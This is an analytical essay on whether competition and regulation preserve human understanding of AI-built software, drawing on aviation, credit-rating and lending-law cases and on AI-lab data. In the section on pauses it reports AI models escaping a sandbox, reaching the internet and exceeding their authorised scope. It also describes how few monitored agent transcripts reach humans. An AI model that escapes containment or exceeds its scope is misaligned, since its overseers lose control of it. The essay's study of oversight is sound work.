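The group that wrote the shuttle's flight software kept formal inspections long after most companies had dropped them. Charles Fishman reported in *Fast Company* in 1996 that it had 260 people and an annual budget of $35 million for about 420,000 lines of code, or about $83 a line each year. The three latest versions at the time had one known error each.

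These methods mainly show that software does what its designers specified. Boeing's mistake with MCAS was in the design and in the assumptions about how pilots would respond, so even code that met the specification perfectly would have pushed the nose down when the sensor failed.

### What kept the surviving checks in place

Four conditions might explain why some checks lasted: an outside authority, liability for harm, visible failures, and costs that fall equally on rivals.

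| Check | Outside authority | Liability | Visible failures | Equal costs for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Can refuse a sale | Substantial | Often only through trials | Mostly |
| Critical flight software | Can refuse certification | Substantial | Yes | Mostly |
| 737 MAX certification | Relied heavily on Boeing's staff | Substantial | Yes, but late | Partly |
| Shuttle inspections | Weak | Limited | Yes, but rare | No direct rivals |
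| Credit ratings | Weak before the crisis | Limited | Hidden while house prices rose | No |
| Formal code inspections | Usually none | Usually limited | Often, and cheap to fix | No |

Whether a costly check survives seems to depend most on whether an authority can stop a sale. A drug company that skips a trial gains no advantage over its rivals, because it cannot sell the drug. By contrast, a rating agency that insisted on loan-level data could lose the customer to a less demanding competitor. Where an authority can block sales, a check's survival depends less on failures being visible. Regulators demand drug trials because a patient who takes a useless drug may recover anyway.

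Liability is a weak substitute for checks when the harm comes late. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims over its ratings, years after it earned the fees. Boeing's managers accepted the risk despite the company's large legal exposure, probably because they did not think a crash was likely.

The 737 MAX shows that a regulator needs more than legal power. The FAA could have refused certification, but it needed its own experts and full information to know that it should. Boeing also faced somewhat lower costs than a maker designing a new aircraft, because the rules for modified aircraft let it meet some older standards.

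Quality assurance at NASA shrank, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the agency's workplace safety programmes in good health. One NASA depot had gone more than 750 days without an accident that kept someone off work, and an outside agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, had formally recognised its programme. Managers can see and count injuries, whereas a missed fault in a shuttle part might have no effect for years. Six checks are too few to separate the four conditions reliably, but budget pressure alone does not easily explain why workplace safety fared better than quality assurance.

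### What transfers to AI-built systems

Vaughan's account applies well to AI-driven engineering. A team that merges a thousand AI-written changes without understanding them, and sees no serious failure, will reasonably worry less each time. But those successes are weak evidence that there is no rare fault, just as safe flights with damaged seals were weak evidence that a launch in unusually cold weather would be safe. A team could guard against this by deciding, before it gets used to anomalies, which ones must stop a release.

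The FAA spent about five years on one aircraft, and a drug trial can examine one product in detail. A software company may release hundreds of changes a week, too many to certify each one fully. Software is also usually easier to withdraw than an aircraft or a drug, so regulators have less reason to demand the same proof before every release.

The greatest difference is that the surviving checks don't necessarily require understanding. The FDA can approve a drug when nobody knows how it works, if trials show it is safe and effective. Drug trials have lasted a long time, which is good evidence that testing can survive commercial pressure but poor evidence that a requirement to understand the product can. An AI-built system could pass equally demanding tests without any of its users understanding how it works.

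The earlier checks closest to legibility fared badly. NASA let its drawings fall out of date, rating analysts lacked data on the loans, and the FAA certified an aircraft without understanding MCAS. In each case, people kept inspecting, rating or certifying after losing some of the knowledge that made this work useful. An organisation that wants to preserve understanding would need to test for it separately, for example by asking reviewers to predict how a system will behave when one of its sensors fails.

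## Does competition push AI developers to give up human understanding?

Competition may push AI developers to give up human understanding. If requiring people to understand the work slows a developer down, a rival that drops the requirement could release a better model first, win the customers and spend the revenue on the next model. Credit-rating agencies faced similar pressure before 2008, and relaxed their checks partly because banks could take their business to a rival.

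### A race between two developers

The best-known model of this pressure comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each developer i has a capability cᵢ and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. Safety takes time, so a developer's score in the race is

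scoreᵢ = cᵢ − sᵢ.

The highest score wins, and a disaster pays every developer zero.

Suppose the loser also gets nothing, and one developer has a capability of 0.9 and its rival 0.6. The rival can reach a score of almost 0.6 by giving up nearly all its safety. The leader therefore has to keep its own score at 0.6 to be sure of winning, so its safety level can be no higher than its lead in capability, which is 0.3.

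Legibility fits the model if it slows developers down and helps people prevent disasters. In an example with invented figures, two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth 100. If only one drops legibility, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%. Each developer that drops legibility also adds ten percentage points to the risk of a disaster.

| Who drops legibility | Risk of disaster | Expected payoffs |
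|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45 each |
| One developer | 20% | 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 for that developer, 0.8 × 0.3 × 100 = 24 for the other |
| Both | 30% | 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35 each |

A developer does better by dropping legibility, whatever its rival does. Its payoff rises from 45 to 56 if the rival keeps legibility, and from 24 to 35 if the rival drops it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers drop legibility and expect 35 each, although they would expect 45 each if both kept it.

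The dilemma disappears if dropping legibility is dangerous enough. Suppose that when only one developer drops it, the risk of disaster rises to 40% instead of 20%. That developer then expects 42 and its rival 18. Neither gains by dropping legibility first, because each expects 45 if both keep it. The break-even risk is about 36%.

Fear can still start a race. A developer that expects its rival to drop legibility would get only 18 by keeping its own, but 20 by dropping it too, even if the risk then rose to 60%. The outcome therefore depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

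### Would a worse disaster stop the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that developers may race no matter how large the catastrophe they risk, because they lose so much by coming second.

The example shows how both views can be right. Suppose a disaster also causes each developer an extra loss of D. Dropping legibility brings a gain of 11 but adds ten percentage points to the risk of disaster, so a developer should keep legibility if D exceeds 110. But if it believes its rival will create the same risk anyway, it will expect a disaster to be just as likely either way, so the size of D no longer affects its choice.

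The effect of competition also depends on who bears the risk. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that ignore safety move faster and save money but bear the risk themselves. This fits most software failures, which mainly hurt one company and its customers, better than it fits a catastrophe that ruins everyone.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that a race can look like a prisoner's dilemma but denies that racing is in a party's own interest, partly because it makes rivals more likely to race too. In the original example, a developer that drops legibility gets 56 if its rival doesn't follow, but 35 if it does. The developer does better to keep legibility if its rival is more than 52% likely to follow.

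This argument works less well for legibility than for the speed of development. Outsiders can see when a company releases a new model, but not how many of its engineers read the code. A developer could drop legibility without provoking a response, and its rivals could suspect it of doing so when it had not.

### More automation or less understanding?

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own work AI does. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), citing the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

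Such figures depend on what the company counts. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* later disputed claims that this had happened even at Anthropic. The prospectus does not define a "contribution", and no outside party has verified its figures.

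Engineers may still understand their company's code even when AI writes much of it. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed and accepted it. That figure is now old, and it does not measure how carefully engineers review the code.

The amount of code is better evidence. According to the prospectus, the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who contributed 71 lines a day in 2024 and 45 times as many now would need about eight hours a day just to read them, at the 400 lines an hour assumed for the Bun port. Some of the increase may be bulk changes that need little reading, but if most of it is ordinary code, many engineers cannot be reading everything they submit.

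The code may still be easy to follow for anyone who tries. Anthropic says many of its staff considered Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 but about equal by mid-2026. Quality here includes whether another engineer can understand the code and build on it. The company's most direct evidence of lost understanding is one employee's remark that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

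Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The rating shows how the company divides the work between Claude and people, but not whether the supervisor could find a mistake in it.

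About 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and software checks all their actions. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. People therefore see very little of what the agents do, though they might learn nothing useful from most of the transcripts they don't see.

Keeping people involved also takes a lot of time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Removing people would save less than that, because agents need some of the instructions they wait for. But the possible saving gives Anthropic a strong incentive to involve people less, whatever its rivals do.

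### What outsiders cannot see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but staff told it that AI mainly assisted them. These findings are evidence of faster automation, but they don't show that researchers are losing track of their work.

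Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Competition therefore made the research less legible to the public, even if Anthropic's own staff still understood it. The secrecy may also have a safety benefit if it slows other developers down.

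Without such access, outsiders have little evidence. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost wholly on companies' "patchy, voluntary releases." *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that existing data may not show whether people's ability to oversee this research is keeping pace with it.

### A withdrawn pledge and several pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. It removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

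This closely resembles the result in the 2016 model, where a developer's lead limits how many safety precautions it can take. However, the pledge covered safeguards in general. Its removal shows that rivalry can weaken a burdensome commitment, but it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic understood less afterwards.

Anthropic's later statements also show the influence of rivals. The company says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve self-improving AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

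However, both Anthropic and OpenAI accepted delays in 2026. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. That month, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says training restarted on 1 October. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

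These delays are good evidence that developers do not always put speed first, but they did little to improve legibility. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the September pause to tighten security and to block internet access, which engineers can do without understanding anything a model has produced.

The training pauses were also short and followed serious incidents. Eleven days is 3% of a year. If maintaining human understanding slowed development by 10%, the developer would lose more than a month every year, usually with no recent emergency to justify the delay.

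### Would customers or insurers pay for it?

A developer could keep its work legible in a competitive market if enough customers paid extra for legibility. In November 2026 Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026) reports that these customers more often valued AI for getting more work done or improving service than for cutting costs. Customers with those priorities have more reason to reward speed than legibility.

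One law firm did spend extra time to preserve human understanding. Its junior lawyers were learning less because AI wrote the first drafts of some documents, so the firm had junior and senior lawyers correct those drafts together. The need to train junior staff is also a reason for a software company to keep some human review. But this is only one firm's experience, and the firm was trying to understand its own work, not paying more for an AI system that people can understand.

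Insurance might make legibility profitable in a similar way. In the sorting example, the readable program reduces expected failure losses by $8,000, and an insurer could pass that saving on as a lower premium. Without the savings on repairs, though, the lower premium would not cover the $10,000 lost in speed. The insurer would also need enough claims data to know that readable programs fail less often.

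### Losing understanding without choosing to

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society's main systems through ordinary trends and incentives, even without hostile AI or a single great breakthrough. According to the paper, this loss could eventually lead to an existential catastrophe that nobody chose, through a long series of smaller decisions that each seemed reasonable.

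This could happen on a small scale in code review. A team lets agents approve routine changes. After a year, its engineers know less about the code, so they find fewer faults in the changes they still review. The manager sees that human review catches little and cuts it further. Each cut makes the next one look more sensible, until nobody on the team can take over when the agents fail.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A long interruption could give people time to catch up. Anthropic says a shortage of chips or energy could cause one, though it considers a stall unlikely. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress but had no confidence in that conclusion. The interruptions of 2026 lasted only days or weeks, and a longer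 one would help only if companies used it to study their systems.

People can also keep influence over systems they do not understand. A hospital's managers can replace a bad scheduling program without reading its code, provided they can see that it works badly and have an alternative. People who stop understanding a system are most likely to lose influence over it when its faults are hard to see or every alternative is equally opaque. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible way for this loss of influence to spread through society, but the evidence from AI companies covers only the early steps.

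### Rivals or ordinary costs?

A company may drop legibility because its rivals do, or because legibility would cost more than it is worth even without rivals. In the sorting example, a company without rivals is $16,000 a year better off with the readable program. If choosing that program would cost the company $20,000 in business lost to a faster competitor, the fast program becomes the better choice. But at ten times the workload, the fast program is the better choice even without competition.

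The evidence that rivalry influences developers is strongest for their decisions about how quickly to build new models and how much to publish about them. Anthropic has made its willingness to slow down depend on what its competitors do, and one of its founders cited competition as a reason for the redactions. These decisions can leave people less time to understand a model, or less information about it.

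Competition explains less about everyday code review. Reviewers' time costs money in any market, and an automated reviewer can do some of their work. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. At the company He and colleagues studied, substantive reviews became rarer after management set a target of doubling output. Competition may have been behind that target, but a monopoly would also want its engineers to produce twice as much. Most companies would therefore probably stop reading many routine changes even without rivals.

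A company with both internal tools and products that face competition could test whether competition reduces human review. It would compare how much review has fallen in each, using projects with similar amounts of AI-written code where a failure would likely do similar harm. If review had fallen equally in both, rivalry would probably not be the direct cause. An agreement between competitors to keep human review would then have limited effect, because each company would still save money by quietly dropping the review.

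## Can laws or agreements protect human understanding?

Laws and agreements can protect human understanding only if somebody can detect breaches and punish them. An agreement among rivals is meant to stop any of them from winning customers by dropping human review, but a company that breaks it secretly can still win them, and saves its reviewers' time as well. In the earlier example of two equally capable developers, dropping legibility was worth 11 to each of them, whatever the other did. A fine outweighs that gain if

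(chance of detection) × (fine) > 11.

If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 22. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 110, which is more than the prize of 100 the developers are competing for.

### The duty to explain a refusal of credit

Credit scoring is the longest-running test of a legal duty to explain. In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to make American lenders give reasons for refusing credit, in order to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct mistakes. A lender can't simply tell applicants that their score was too low.

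The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored, so the lender has to know which factors mattered. But the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant. A letter can list "length of residence" without explaining that the applicant moved too recently.

One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who barely passed. Suppose those people average 40 points for payment history, 20 for length of residence and 30 for existing debts, and a refused applicant scores 36, 8 and 27. The largest shortfall is 12 points, for length of residence, so the lender gives that as the main reason. With a scorecard, this takes only subtraction. Boosted trees do not assign separate points to each factor,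 so the lender needs another program to estimate how much each one mattered, and the estimate may be wrong.

The CFPB has come close to banning models that lenders cannot understand. Its *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) told lenders not to use an algorithm too complex for them to identify the specific reasons for a refusal, and did not accept a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" as a defence. It also warned that explanations produced afterwards only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy.

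The CFPB withdrew this document on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes the agency made to its credit rules in July 2026, none of which concerns that duty.

The duty probably made scorecards more attractive, but lenders had other reasons to use them, including low cost, so the law's effect is hard to isolate. The law evidently did not rule out complex models, since the CFPB saw a need to warn lenders about them in 2022.

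Enforcement is also weak. Applicants can see whether they received a letter, but not whether length of residence really decided the outcome. Only someone with access to the model can check that. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* says the CFPB has dismissed most of its enforcement actions. Applicants can sue, but the law caps punitive damages at $10,000 for an individual and $500,000 for a class action. Neither amount does much to deter a large lender that expects few lawsuits.

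### What banks must know about their models

In 2011, American regulators also issued guidance to banks on "model risk", the risk of losing money by relying on a faulty or misused model. They asked banks to document their models in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works. In April 2026, regulators replaced this guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies. They also rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

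The new guidance still recommends that independent experts challenge a bank's models and that users understand the models' limitations. However, it treats interpretability measures as only one way to check a model's design. Another is to compare the model with other models, which doesn't require anyone to understand how it works. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize even those banks for ignoring it.

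Supervisors can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models in an "unsafe or unsound" way. But Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that two of the three agencies have redefined that phrase to focus on material financial risk. So a bank is unlikely to be punished merely because nobody there understands a model that has performed well so far.

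The guidance does not cover generative AI, AI agents, or ordinary software that follows fixed rules. If an agent writes a bank's payment software, the guidance will usually apply to neither the agent nor the software, and the bank can choose its own controls.

### When is it a mistake to require simple models?

Regulators could go further and require lenders to use models simple enough to read. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) works out when this is inefficient, comparing it with a rule that lets the lender use any model but constrains a short summary of its predictions.

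Let f be the model the lender prefers and f* the one the regulator would prefer. For any function g, let U(g) be the mean squared error left over when a few chosen variables summarise g as well as they can in a linear equation. If lender and regulator want different predictions for the same population, the regulator does better to allow complex models and check the summary when

U(f − f*) < U(f*).

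In other words, the disagreement has to be easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model. For example, the ideal model may need hundreds of variables, while the regulator and the lender disagree mainly about home-equity loans, which can be a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. The regulator can then constrain how the model treats those loans and leave the rest to the lender. If they disagree in many subtle ways, a simple model may be safer. The theorem assumes that the regulator knows the underlying data and gets an honest summary. Both would be hard to ensure in practice.

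Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 Americans who had opened credit cards in 2012. The lender used boosted trees and 518 variables to predict who would repay. The regulator also wanted minority and other applicants to receive similar scores, and it could constrain a five-variable summary of the model. The summary used the variables that best predicted repayment in the "general" check and those that best predicted minority status in the "targeted" check.

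| Lender's model | Mean squared error | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 0.0934 | 4.55 points |
| Boosted trees, general check | 0.1025 | 0.87 points |
| Boosted trees, targeted check | 0.1031 | 0.04 points |
| Linear model with five variables | 0.1103 | 1.79 points |

The simple model's error was 18% higher than that of the unconstrained trees. With the targeted check, the error was 10% higher and the approval gap almost disappeared. The check did not make the trees legible, because the regulator saw only five coefficients.

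In a second test, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. Blattner and colleagues report that both the regulator and the lender were better off with constrained complex models than with simple ones, but their figures do not fully support this for the lender. If the lender gives a recession 20% weight, as they assume, its average error is 0.131 with the targeted check, which is higher than the 0.123 with its own simple model.

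The comparison also overstates the legibility tax, because a five-variable linear model is much cruder than the interpretable models that lost no accuracy in the FICO competition. A fairer test would compare the boosted trees with an additive model on the same 518 variables.

The legal basis for using such a check to narrow approval gaps has since weakened. As Cooley explains, the July 2026 changes removed the test for practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Legal 500 reports that 14 state attorneys general still support that kind of protection.

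### Rudin's rule

Rudin's proposal avoids much of this problem. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she suggests that for certain serious decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Under this rule, a lender would have to use an additive model if one performed as well as the boosted trees, but would not have to use the five-variable model, which was clearly less accurate.

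A regulator would still have to define "equally well". On test samples that vary as much as FICO's, a black box could score half a point higher by luck. If the rule required exact equality, that lead would be enough to justify the black box. The regulator would have to set a tolerance in advance, like ε in the definition of the Rashomon set. That tolerance would be the largest gross tax the rule could impose.

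A company could also avoid the rule by not looking hard for an interpretable model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try to build one. Rudin's weaker proposal addresses this by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. A company could still tune the interpretable model badly, so the regulator might let outside teams compete on the same data, as FICO did.

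### What current AI rules require

Most current AI rules require documents, notices or audits. A few require a person to understand something about the system, but none of those in the table requires anyone to follow a model's calculation or read the code an AI system writes.

| Rule | Main demands | What must a person understand? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Interpretable outputs and human oversight of high-risk systems | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output |
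| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for people affected by certain high-risk decisions | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Colorado's automated-decision law | Notices, data correction and human review | Enough for a "meaningful" review |
| California's privacy regulations | Notices and, in many cases, an opt-out for major automated decisions | Nothing, unless a person takes part in the decision |
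| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Nothing specific |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits of AI developers | Nothing specific |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Nothing specific |

The EU AI Act comes closest to protecting legibility. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and override it. High-risk uses include credit scoring and hiring, but general coding agents are not on the list. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

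Colorado's law explicitly takes the legibility tax into account. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), people can ask for meaningful human review of an adverse decision, but only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". A company can refuse because of the cost or a shortage of qualified staff, but it must support the refusal with specific evidence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement.

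California's privacy regulations give companies an incentive to pay people to understand the output of automated systems. The rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 2027, don't cover a decision if a person is properly involved in it. That person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

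SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. An auditor, including one working under the Illinois law, can check whether a developer follows its safety plan, but the plan might not require anyone to understand the model's work.

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) had signed the White House accord. The accord covers many of the main rivals, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that breaches it can expect no fine.

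### What developers have proposed

Researchers from competing companies have also asked developers to protect the legibility of models' written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) urged developers to measure how well people and other models can monitor this reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. Its contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK AI Security Institute.

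Developers have made more progress on measuring legibility than on preserving it. Google DeepMind published the prompt behind its scoring method, so other developers can easily use it. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that it was harder to monitor. Publishing a score lets outsiders see a decline, but the developer can still release the model.

A promise to keep reasoning monitorable may not protect human understanding either. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* suggests future research on whether AI monitors can understand reasoning that people cannot. If they can, a developer could keep its promise even after its own staff could no longer follow what the model writes.

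In September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing that AI companies embed outside evaluators, that developers coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedding evaluators on its own and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match it. The other two proposals need cooperation from competitors or governments, and an agreement among rivals to slow down could also conflict with competition law. The White House accord followed later that month, but its main terms do not limit the pace of development.

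METR's examination of Anthropic is the clearest published example of what such access can provide. It began before the essay appeared, so it does not prove that Anthropic has carried out its new commitment. Anthropic's redactions also limited what the public could learn. Embedded evaluators could protect legibility more directly by testing whether a company's engineers can find faults in its AI-written code, an ability that is hard to judge from documents.

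### Objections to regulating legibility

Many people expect such rules to produce paperwork instead of understanding, as already happens in code review when reviewers approve changes without comment. A regulator could reduce the problem by having an outside evaluator run a planted-fault test, like those suggested earlier, with recent code changes and randomly chosen engineers.

Such a test would also partly answer the objection that nobody can measure understanding. Suppose 50 engineers each have two hours to find one planted fault, and the company passes if at least 35 succeed. If each engineer has an 80% chance of finding the fault, the company has about a 97% chance of passing. If each has only a 60% chance, the company's chance of passing is about 10%. The engineers' 100 hours would cost $10,000 at $100 an hour, plus the evaluator's costs. Planted faults may be easier to spot than the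 mistakes AI systems make, so evaluators should also use faults from past failures.

Strict rules are less likely to drive AI developers abroad if they cover any company that sells its product in the country, wherever it is based. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe, and an American lender can't avoid its duty to give reasons by running its model overseas. Such rules have less influence over AI research that a company never sells, so an international agreement would be most useful there. A government can also weaken legibility rules without any company moving, as the withdrawn credit guidance shows.

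Finally, the rules could entrench large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. A $10,000 test is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $1 million a year, but only 0.0001% for one that earns $10 billion. Regulators can exempt small companies, as the Federal Reserve's guidance generally does for smaller banks, but a large company might then buy opaque software from an exempt supplier. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that suppliers may not give banks their code, data or methods, but still advises banks to learn how a supplier's model works. If that advice were binding, large companies would be responsible for understanding the software they buy, which would give small suppliers a commercial reason to make their products legible.
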